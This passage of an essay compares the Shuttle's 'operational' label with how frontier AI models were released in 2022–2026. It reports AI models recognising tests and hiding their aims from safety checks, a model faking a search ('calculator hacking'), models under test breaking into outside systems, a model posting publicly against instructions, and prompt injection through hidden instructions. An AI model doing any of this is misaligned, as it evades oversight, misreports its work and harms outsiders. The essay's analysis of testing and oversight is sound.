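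But changes are a poor test of whether a vehicle is finished. Manufacturers also keep modifying airliners after they enter service. And if NASA had frozen the Shuttle's design in 1995, as Kraft advised, it would have left the foam ramps unchanged.

The meaning that best fits the accident is that people did not yet understand how the vehicle behaved in the conditions it met. After more than 20 years, NASA could not explain why foam came off the tank. Engineers had made vent holes in the foam because they thought trapped gas was pushing it off, but experiments after the accident suggested other causes. Investigators cut open foam ramps on unflown tanks and found defects that nobody had known about. NASA also had not tested whether the panels on the front of the wing could survive a blow from a large piece of foam, so the board had to run that test itself.

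By 2003 NASA's engineers did know a great deal about flying the orbiter, and the board thought the programme was usually very active in reducing danger. A machine can be well understood in some respects and experimental in others. Calling the whole Shuttle either "operational" or "developmental" hides this. It would have been more useful to ask which requirements the Shuttle was failing to meet and whether anyone knew why.

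### Objections to the finding

The board also wrote that the Shuttle was "not inherently unsafe", and that NASA could go on flying it for years if it made the recommended changes. This was consistent with calling the Shuttle developmental, because people often fly developmental vehicles, as NASA did with the X-15. The board objected to how NASA managed the Shuttle, so it could still support more flights.

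More seriously, the board never said when a spacecraft would stop being developmental. It called all human spaceflight developmental, for reasons that would hold for decades, such as the energy needed to reach orbit and the small number of flights. If every crewed spacecraft is developmental whatever its record, the label can't help anyone choose between two of them or decide whether to launch one. People may also stop listening to a warning that never changes.

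The board's practical measures are less open to this criticism. If NASA had followed them in October 2002, the programme's managers would have needed permission from engineers outside the programme to fly again without a fix, because the loss of foam on STS-112 broke a design requirement. Those engineers could still have made a mistake, but they would have had to ask why the foam was falling, and they would have had no reason to care about 19 February 2004. A rule like this about unexplained failures could also apply to a vehicle in regular service, so nobody would have to settle whether the Shuttle was developmental.

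Cost-cutting and habit may explain the accident well enough without the label. NASA began cutting Shuttle costs in 1991, four years before Kraft called the vehicle mature. Kraft's team had been asked to find savings, so it may have chosen the description that would justify them. NASA had started to accept foam losses in the 1980s and was calling them a turnaround issue by 1990, when the word "operational" was out of favour. Diane Vaughan's "normalization of deviance" fits the foam as well as the O-rings, and the board adopted the term.

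These facts show that the label did not start the problem, though it may have made it worse. An agency short of money has to choose what to cut, and the belief that the Shuttle was mature made inspections and safety staff look like reasonable choices. Kraft's report makes that argument openly, which is better evidence than exists for most of the safety cuts before Challenger. The label's link to the foam is weaker. The assumption that Shuttles could fly to a timetable helped create the pressure of 2002, but there is no record of anyone at the October review saying that NASA could ignore the foam because the Shuttle was operational.

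The historian Matthew Hersch goes further in *Dark Star* (2023). He disputes the usual view that a bad management culture gave engineers false confidence in the Shuttle, and argues that its design doomed it from the start. In his account, many people understood that it was a technology demonstrator, meant to keep Americans in space until there was money for something better. If he is right, the board was correct about what the Shuttle was but wrong to suppose that its own people had misunderstood it. His argument helps explain why the orbiter sat beside a tank that shed debris and why its crew had no means of escape during launch. It is less helpful in explaining why managers refused to look for damage in 2003, when the design was the same as in 1988.

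### The last 22 flights

NASA did not launch another Shuttle until July 2005. It removed the foam from the bipod struts and used electric heaters to keep ice off them. Crews inspected the heat shield in orbit with cameras and lasers on a long boom, and astronauts on the station photographed the underside of each arriving orbiter. If the damage was too bad for re-entry, the crew could wait on the station for a second Shuttle to rescue them.

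On the first flight back, the tank lost a large piece of foam from a different ramp. The foam missed the orbiter, but NASA stopped flying for another year and removed that ramp as well. After two and a half years of work following Columbia, NASA still did not understand the material. Wayne Hale, who became the programme's manager in 2005, later wrote that NASA had wrongly blamed the workers who applied the foam. Engineers eventually found that filling a tank with very cold fuel, emptying it and refilling it could crack the foam.

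NASA also created a centre for independent engineering studies and gave its engineers a line of authority separate from the programme's managers. In June 2006 the agency's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against the next launch because they still worried about foam on other parts of the tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. He argued that the danger was mainly to the orbiter, since the crew could shelter on the station, and that a long delay would lead to a rushed schedule later. The two officials did not appeal, and the flight went well. NASA was still weighing the risk from foam against its schedule, but this time the objections reached the person making the decision and the crew had a refuge.

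President Bush had already announced in January 2004 that NASA would retire the Shuttle when it finished building the station, which he expected to happen in 2010. The planned retirement removed most of the reason for the full recertification the board had wanted, although the final three missions did not fly until 2011.

All 22 crews that flew after Columbia came home, but the chance of that would have been about two in three even if the risk had stayed at its earlier average of two losses in 113 flights. Better evidence that the Shuttle had become safer is that NASA had removed the largest known pieces of dangerous foam and begun checking for damage before each crew came back.

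## How frontier AI models are labelled and released, 2022–2026

When NASA called the Shuttle "operational", it treated a vehicle in regular service as one whose testing was finished. Companies that sell frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day, release them under labels such as "research preview", "preview", "trusted access" and "generally available". Most of these labels describe only the service, so a customer can learn from them who may use a model and on what terms, but seldom how well it has to work.

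The best known of these companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini.

### From "research preview" to general availability

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free "research preview". OpenAI (2022) said it wanted feedback from users to learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses, and hoped they would report problems "that we are not already aware of". It warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, might answer a question phrased one way but not another, and would sometimes follow harmful instructions. In the Shuttle's terms, OpenAI was describing a developmental vehicle. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "very much a research release", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*.

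ChatGPT was widely used despite its modest label. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted an account in which OpenAI employees bet on how many people would try it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, had not realized the launch was happening. The phrase "low-key research preview" became a joke inside the company, and staff put it on laptop stickers.

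In business software, "preview" has a narrower meaning. Google Cloud, which rents computing power and AI models to companies, says in its documentation that previews generally come without guarantees of uptime or technical support, while generally available products are ready for everyday business use. These commitments concern service, so a model can meet them and still give wrong answers.

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it used "preview" for a model it considered too capable to release to the public, whereas OpenAI in 2022 had used the word for a model it released but considered unfinished. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought models of this class were too dangerous to release because they were so good at finding security weaknesses in software. Selected organizations could use the model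 through a scheme called Project Glasswing, and Google Cloud offered it to some of its customers in "Private Preview". WaveSpeed's *What is Claude Mythos Preview* quotes Anthropic as saying that it did not plan to make this model generally available but hoped eventually to offer others like it "at scale".

Anthropic released a version to the public on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that in less than three months the company had gone from thinking no existing safeguards were sufficient to selling Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions. Vetted customers got Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic has kept this arrangement, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". It released version 5.2 of both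 on 9 November.

OpenAI similarly divided access to GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company released it to a limited set of organizations on 3 September and promised paying customers access within days. OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Astra was the first model to reach the level OpenAI calls "critical" in cybersecurity, which means it might find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help.

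| Label | Example | Who could use it | What the developer offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research preview | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Anyone, free | Regular updates, and a list of known faults |
| Private preview | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Selected organizations | Early access, with no plan for general release |
| Phased release | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Selected organizations, then paying customers | Ordinary access for most, full cyber abilities for a few |
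| Trusted access | Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Organizations that pass a check | A published price and fewer restrictions |
| General availability | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Customers generally | A published price, and no retirement before 9 November 2027 |

TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the retirement date, a commitment that a business can plan around, much as satellite owners planned around a launch date. None of the labels in the table includes a minimum success rate.

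### Sales pages, system cards and a prospectus

On 17 November OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with the slogan "A new standard for professional work". *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends the model for customers' "hardest projects" and advertises professional work that matches industry standards. OpenAI has been more careful in its terms of use. The 2024 version told customers that output might not always be accurate and that they should not treat it as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice.

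The technical detail is in the system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model and the risks and safeguards it has identified. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day of the launch. The card has separate sections on whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, attack computer systems or speed up AI research, and another headed "Blocker Deception", but few customers will read it all. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reads such cards closely for his subscribers, remarks in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that much of their content has to be there "in case something goes wrong" but looks just as one would expect.

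Developers also revise their cards after release. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) corrected some results on health questions in September because it had set up the test wrongly. It also updated some of its alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends. A week later, less than four weeks after launching Astra, it added an appendix on "dots", a new product made up of "always-on agents" that run on the same model. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs or using websites. The corrections are to OpenAI's credit, but the appendix shows how much the use of a model can change after release.

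Some developers admit that they don't fully understand the models they sell. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that developers don't know how their own models work, and that this concern is justified. Engineers write the program that trains a model, but the model's abilities emerge from the training, and nobody can identify them by reading the code. Amodei hoped that research into models' internal workings would soon be able to detect most of their problems.

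Anthropic had not solved this by October 2026, when it published the prospectus for its initial public offering. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic said it relies on judgement calls to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The company could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would recognize every capability it should restrict.

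NASA's managers were far more confident about the Shuttle than a company that tells investors its product might contribute to a catastrophe. Such a company does admit its doubts, but in a document for shareholders. A customer who reads only the launch page will mostly see what the model can do.

### How often the models succeed

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a task takes skilled people. It has a model attempt a set of timed tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's "50 per cent time horizon" is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent success rate.

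METR's estimate of this number rose from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR cautions that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the test can no longer measure the best models reliably.

A system that fails half the time is useful only to someone who can check its work. METR therefore also estimates an 80 per cent horizon, which is much shorter. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, its first estimates were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. METR has since revised its method, and newer models do much better, but the pair of numbers shows how much the standard matters. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, METR's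 kind of curve has the form

chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *k* measures how steeply success falls with length. The two estimates for Opus 4.5 give a *k* of about 0.58. For a success rate of 98 per cent, the figure the Office of Technology Assessment used for the Shuttle, the curve then gives a task of about 22 seconds. This is only an illustration, because the curve may not hold so far from the two estimates, and a few faulty test questions would be enough to distort it. But a horizon of several hours clearly does not mean that a customer can hand over several hours of work and stop checking.

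In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from research not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results.

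By the strict standard of demonstrated reliability, frontier models are developmental systems when they do long tasks unsupervised. "Developmental" fits less well for short tasks that someone checks, so one label can't describe the whole product, as was also true of the Shuttle.

### Comparisons with Challenger

The security researcher Johann Rehberger has already compared AI with the Shuttle in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on his site, Embrace The Red. He argues that the industry risks repeating the cultural failures that contributed to the Challenger disaster, "quietly normalizing warning signs while progress marches forward". He applies Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance" to people's growing reliance on the output of language models, especially models acting as agents, although the models remain unreliable.

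His main concern is attacks such as prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or e-mail, and an agent that reads it may follow them as if its user had given them. Willison (2025) recommended the essay because it addressed his own worry that nobody would care about such attacks until one did serious economic harm.

A month later, Willison (2026) forecast in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* that coding agent security would suffer a "Challenger disaster" within a year. He wrote that many programmers, himself included, gave these agents almost complete control of their computers and felt a little safer each time nothing went wrong. In the worst case he imagined, a malicious prompt would spread from one programmer's computer to another through the code packages they publish.

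NASA's managers took the same comfort from each safe return with damaged O-rings, and the absence of a disaster so far is equally weak evidence here. But Willison also acknowledges that every six months he had predicted a headline-grabbing attack, and each time it had not happened. People who forecast disaster are hard to prove wrong if they don't say what would count against them, so his one-year deadline is useful.

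The serious incidents of 2026 arose from developers' own tests, not from someone tricking a customer's agent, as in the one he described. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported cases in which models under test got into other organizations' systems, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In one, two models that OpenAI was testing were involved in a security breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The tests affected outsiders before any release label applied.

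Rehberger and Willison are mainly concerned with habits, which can go wrong under any label. Whether AI companies are also repeating NASA's mistake of calling the Shuttle "operational" depends on how they decide to release a model and what changes after release.

### Does evidence or commercial need decide the release?

NASA wanted a space station and satellite contracts when it declared the Shuttle operational, and AI companies also have commercial reasons to launch models. Fortune noted that Anthropic released Fable 5 just over a week after filing confidentially to sell shares. CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up* presents the launch as an attempt to strengthen the company's position before the share sale. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all launched new flagship models within ten days in November.

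Anthropic has also loosened a promise that might have stopped a release. Its safety policy used to require it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it changed the policy so that it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the company will not slow down alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use its models to build better ones.

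A respectable argument for the change is that if one company stops and its competitors don't, the public faces much the same danger and the most cautious developer has less influence. But a company that follows this reasoning can learn that its safeguards are inadequate and still continue because its competitors are continuing, so evidence about its own model would no longer be enough to decide whether it stops.

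The timing of a launch is weaker evidence of motive than it looks, because these companies release models so often that almost any launch will fall close to a filing or a rival's announcement. Between April and June, Anthropic added the safeguards that distinguish Fable from Mythos, and it reserved the less restricted version for vetted customers. If it had cared only about revenue, it could have sold the same abilities to everyone.

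OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence that AI developers are not repeating the mistake. It slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to allow more safety tests once it thought the model might reach the critical level in cybersecurity. In late September it held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI was competing closely with Anthropic for business customers, so holding the model back put it at a disadvantage. NASA did nothing comparable when it declared the Shuttle operational in 1982.

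OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after holding back its predecessor. That might have been long enough to correct the fault. The most convincing evidence of a correction would be a test that the predecessor had failed and Astra passed, with a pass mark OpenAI had set beforehand.

Evidence therefore influences these releases more than it influenced Reagan's announcement, particularly the decisions about who gets the most dangerous abilities. Commercial pressure has more influence on when companies release a model. Anthropic candidly describes release decisions as judgement calls, which means that no fixed standard separates the evidence from the commercial pressure.

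### Do users have another way to get the work done?

By the end of 1985, a large share of US satellites depended on the Shuttle to reach orbit, and customers had to wait years when NASA stopped flying it. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users, far more than any launch vehicle has served, but people can use a product without depending on it. Someone who asks ChatGPT to improve a letter, for example, can write it without help or ask a competing model.

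Competing models are easy to find. The November launches came from three American companies, and TecAdmin lists one from the Chinese company Alibaba in the same period. If one supplier had to withdraw its product, the others could immediately take many of its customers, provided they had enough computing power.

Changing models can still be awkward. TecAdmin warns programmers that Fable 5.2 rejects some settings that earlier Claude models accepted, so software written for one version may fail with the next. All the models in its list are also "closed-weight", so customers can use them only through a supplier and cannot keep a copy. A business that relies on one model's particular behaviour may need weeks to test a substitute.

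Customers of Mythos 5 lost access to the model when it became unavailable, and a notice on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, apologizes for the disruption. A later notice announces that the US government had lifted export controls and that some American organizations had regained access. Agile Business Consortium's *AI Can't Be Agile for You* dates an American export order to 12 June and opens its discussion of over-reliance with "19 days in June". The customers were vetted organizations, many of which used the model to defend computer systems, and they had fewer substitutes than people who use AI to help write letters.

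AI companies may be the users most dependent on their own models. Anthropic told investors that Claude writes a large and growing share of its code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that misaligned behaviour "could undermine that work" or introduce weaknesses into future models. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that such flaws might be hard to detect or repair. If a company checks a new model using an older one with a hidden fault, a rival's model will help only if someone uses it as a second check.

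For most customers, the mistake of 1982 to 1986 has not been repeated, because they have other suppliers. The parallel is closer for security teams that rely on a restricted model, and closest inside the companies, where a model may help produce the evidence for its own safety.

### Do the people exposed know the risk?

Christa McAuliffe heard an honest but vague warning about the Shuttle. AI companies' customers today can find out much more than she could, because system cards are public and outsiders read and criticize them. OpenAI listed ChatGPT's main faults on launch day. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the launch of Astra that "safety has to become our top priority", according to Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards*.

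Much of this information is hard for a customer to use, though. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* calls Astra "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*, Anthropic said that Fable 5.2 did as well as or better than recent versions on most alignment measures, and that high-stakes risks from misalignment remained low. A comparison with an earlier model is informative only to someone who knows how safe that model was, and "low", like Scobee's "serious", is too vague to show how large the risk is.

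The best-known risk estimate comes from Amodei, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. This is a personal judgement about the whole technology, so it doesn't help an accountant estimate how often a model will get a spreadsheet wrong, or a hospital decide whether to let an agent read its e-mail.

Investors received the longest account of AI's risks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares the risk sections of several technology companies' filings, including Anthropic's at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argues that the filing gives the rest of the public far too little information and that AI needs a second prospectus written for them.

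Companies that sell shares list every danger they can think of, partly because investors may sue over anything left out, so a long list of risks is not necessarily frank. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic mentioned the worst dangers only briefly and played them down to sound like a normal company. Still, the filing is public and contains admissions that a buyer would find useful, including that new models might arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate them and protect against their faults.

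People who never chose to use a model are in the weakest position. Hugging Face did not agree to take part in OpenAI's tests, and it could not have read a system card for an unreleased model. Compensation after a larger accident might also be inadequate. Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

Customers who are willing to search are better informed than the Shuttle's passengers were, but they still lack a usable estimate of how often a model fails at the work they want to give it. Outsiders whom an agent might harm have neither the information nor the choice that McAuliffe had.

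### Do checks weaken after release?

NASA relaxed its reporting rules within months of the Shuttle's first operational flight, but AI companies mostly became more cautious in 2026. OpenAI paused some model development for two weeks in the summer after the Hugging Face breach. It paused training of its most capable models again in the autumn and, according to Bloomberg, resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Anthropic announced in August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. It also suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for several weeks.

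In September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated purpose. Developers who use one have to show that it is safe to go ahead, whereas NASA's engineers in 2003 had to prove that Columbia was in danger.

Some checks continue after customers start using a model. Anthropic requires Mythos customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to look for misuse. It is also planning a system to run the same monitoring on data stored by the customer. A software company can monitor its product in use every day, whereas before 2005 NASA did not routinely inspect an orbiter's heat shield until after landing.

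There are also signs of loosening. Anthropic has dropped its pledge to pause. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic says Fable 5.2 blocks about 55 per cent fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1, and Goel reports its claim that the safeguards are just as robust. If both claims are right, the filters have become more accurate. But companies are under steady pressure to relax their filters, because customers complain about blocked requests and not about dangerous ones that get through. An outsider can't tell from the number of blocks alone whether the filters have become more accurate or less strict.

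The strongest evidence of weakening is Anthropic's forecast that it may become less able to measure its models' alignment. If a company's models get better at hiding what its tests are meant to find, the company might keep every test and still learn less from them.

On balance, the developers' checks grew stronger in 2026, but nearly all the improvements came after something had gone wrong. NASA also became stricter after each Shuttle accident, and it relaxed during the years when the Shuttle kept returning safely. The AI companies have not yet gone a year without problems with models this capable, so nobody knows whether they would keep the new checks if they did.

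## Where the comparison between the Shuttle and AI products breaks down

A Shuttle flight cost more than $100 million, so NASA could never have flown enough of them to measure reliability directly. An AI developer can test a model on millions of questions before selling it. Differences like this one can make a premature "operational" label either more or less harmful for an AI product than it was for the Shuttle.

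### Millions of trials before release

For both rockets and AI models, ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3 million trials without a failure. At 50 flights a year, the Shuttle would have needed 60,000 years to complete that many, but an AI developer can test a model on that many short questions before launch.

But a popular model also has far more chances to fail. The table is based on 1.2 billion uses a week, one for each weekly user OpenAI reports, so the true number is probably higher.

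| Failure rate | Clean trials needed | Failures per week at 1.2 billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 1.2 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 1,200 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | 120 |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3 billion | about 1 |

A model could therefore pass a test that could not be run on a rocket and still fail 1,200 times a week. Those failures would matter little if they were badly converted recipes, but a great deal if they were working instructions for making a poison.

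Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, looked for a way to predict such failures without running billions of trials. Most of them worked at Anthropic. A model's answers vary, so a prompt that gets a refusal today may get dangerous instructions once in every thousand attempts. Instead of recording only whether a prompt succeeded, they estimated *p*, its chance of producing the harmful answer, and turned it into a score:

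*s* = −ln(−ln *p*)

Researchers estimated how dangerous the worst prompt would be in a large set by extrapolating from a much smaller test set. Among the most dangerous prompts, the logarithm of the share scoring above *s* falls in roughly a straight line as *s* rises, so they fitted a line to the ten highest test scores and extended it. This resembles measuring how deeply gas had eroded the Shuttle's O-rings instead of counting lost vehicles, because both methods use evidence from trials that ended safely.

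When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts for chemical and biological misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. In most of these experiments they measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, because sampling many complete answers takes a lot of computation. They never forecast for a set more than a thousand times larger than the test set, and going from 1,000 prompts to 1.2 billion uses would mean forecasting for one more than a million times larger. They expect the method to work at that scale, but nobody can easily check.

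An AI developer has much less excuse than NASA for not knowing how often common failures happen. This advantage is much smaller for rare, serious failures, because AI products are used so many times that even a very low failure rate can matter.

### Why tests may not resemble use

This arithmetic assumes that the test questions come from the same mix as the questions users will ask. Test results can mislead when test conditions differ from use. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* reports that a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, made by the software company Epic, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The test records included that information, but it couldn't help detect sepsis in patients who hadn't been diagnosed yet.

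Some users are also hostile. Cold weather damaged the Shuttle's joints by chance, whereas an attacker can try thousands of phrasings and keep the one that works. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt this way, or how people's requests change over time.

OpenAI's researchers have tried to make pre-release tests more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. To forecast how the model would behave after release, they had another model check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they tested the forecasts by running the same checks on real conversations.

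Most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the true rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums but acts as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attributed most of their large errors to differences between the test software and the live product, and they think engineers can fix these differences.

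They also acknowledge that even with better software, simulations can miss rare failures. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. In a week with 1.2 billion uses, it would happen about 120 times.

### Models that recognize a test

An AI model might behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested, which the Shuttle could not do. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, gave 12 models records of conversations and asked whether each was a test or real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model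 from each of the three big American companies did better than that company's older models.

The gap was wider in OpenAI's own tests. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge its own records, it classified at least 98.9 per cent of runs from each traditional kind of test as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. Many of the tests were recognisable by their exam-style questions. The simulated conversations were much harder to tell from real ones, so more realistic testing may solve part of the problem.

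Recognizing a test when asked is different from acting on that recognition. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) argues that safety claims based on tests can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. Li and colleagues cite some evidence that awareness affects behaviour. In these experiments, a model's safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal activity associated with recognizing tests. Tests can therefore overstate or understate a model's safety. The model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because a simulation has no real consequences.

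Developers often look for this problem by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Li and colleagues recount that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found such remarks in up to a third of its runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. The experiments in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) support this warning, because researchers could tell tests from real use in all six models studied by looking only at internal activity.

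*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that the best model in a 2025 study was worse at spotting tests than a simple human baseline. Still, models can spot some tests and the Shuttle could not. This makes a premature "operational" label more serious for AI, because more trials of the same kind would not correct the error.

### Small errors and permanent ones

Most AI errors do much less harm than the Challenger accident, which killed seven people and grounded the Shuttle for 32 months. If a chatbot gives the wrong date for a battle, its user may lose a minute. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also withdraw it within hours. Calling an AI product operational too early therefore does less damage when people use it for small tasks and check the results.

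Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, it cannot take the model back, because anyone with a copy can run it. When OpenAI postponed an open model in 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this as the reason for getting it right before release, according to Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*, a Russian news report.

An agent's actions on other people's systems can be just as hard to undo. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that posted its work on a public website after users had told it to post only on Slack, the company's messaging system. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several outsiders had already copied the method. The company later paused access to the model. No harm resulted, but if the model had posted a password, outsiders would have copied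 that too before the submission was closed.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set five conditions for tracking a risk, one of which was that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". The company is now replacing that policy, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but the distinction between reversible and permanent harm is still useful. Whether a company can reverse a mistake depends less on the model than on what the company allows the model to do.

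### A new model every few months

The Shuttle flew for 30 years with much the same design, so each flight added to that design's record. OpenAI, by contrast, launched GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra went on sale.

Developers replace AI models quickly, so a faulty one may soon be out of use, whereas NASA flew the Shuttle's dangerous booster joint for almost five years. But a new model starts with no record of its own, and its developer has to decide how much of the old model's record still applies.

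Williams and colleagues' results suggest that much of an earlier model's record carries over to its successor. For many kinds of misbehaviour, GPT-5.4's rate was close to GPT-5.2's, and assuming no change predicted the rates about as well overall as the simulation did. That record can therefore serve as a well-informed starting estimate, as engineering evidence does for a new rocket. The simulation was more useful when behaviour changed, predicting better than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

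A developer loses little knowledge about familiar faults by replacing models quickly. Replacing them quickly is more dangerous when faults are new, because users may encounter one before anyone has thought to look for it. Calculator hacking, for example, first appeared with GPT-5.1, so no earlier record could have helped with it.

### No flight envelope

The Shuttle had a flight envelope, the range of conditions in which an aircraft may fly, with limits on such things as air pressure during the climb. NASA therefore knew how much of that range its test flights had left untried. Nobody can define a similar range for a general-purpose model, which may have to review a contract, comfort a teenager and repair a database.

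Designers of AI products have missed conditions of use that seem obvious afterwards. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of "Sydney", Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved strangely in long conversations. Its developers had apparently not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns.

Customers can set an operating envelope for a model themselves. A bank that uses a model only to sort incoming letters into ten categories can test it on last year's letters and have a clerk handle anything unusual. The bank might reasonably call the model operational for that job. But an envelope helps only if people stay inside it, and NASA launched Challenger in far colder conditions than any earlier Shuttle.

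A general claim that a model is ready for work is more misleading than the same claim about the Shuttle, because the model has no defined operating envelope, while NASA could at least specify which work it meant.

### People who never chose to take part

The Shuttle mainly endangered its crew, who had agreed to fly, whereas an AI failure can hurt people who have never used the product. The release record of 2026 shows that models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organizations' systems during testing. Misuse can also endanger outsiders. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic stopped an Iran-linked group that had tried to use Claude to recommend targets among US naval forces.

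Some people in the industry think the danger is exaggerated. According to CBS News, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed warnings of human extinction as "doomsday narratives", and the investor David Sacks said that concern is "becoming a panic". They may be right about the worst forecasts, but the break-ins have already happened.

This difference counts strongly against AI companies, because a better label or a franker system card does not protect someone who never sees it.

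### OpenAI's case for learning by release

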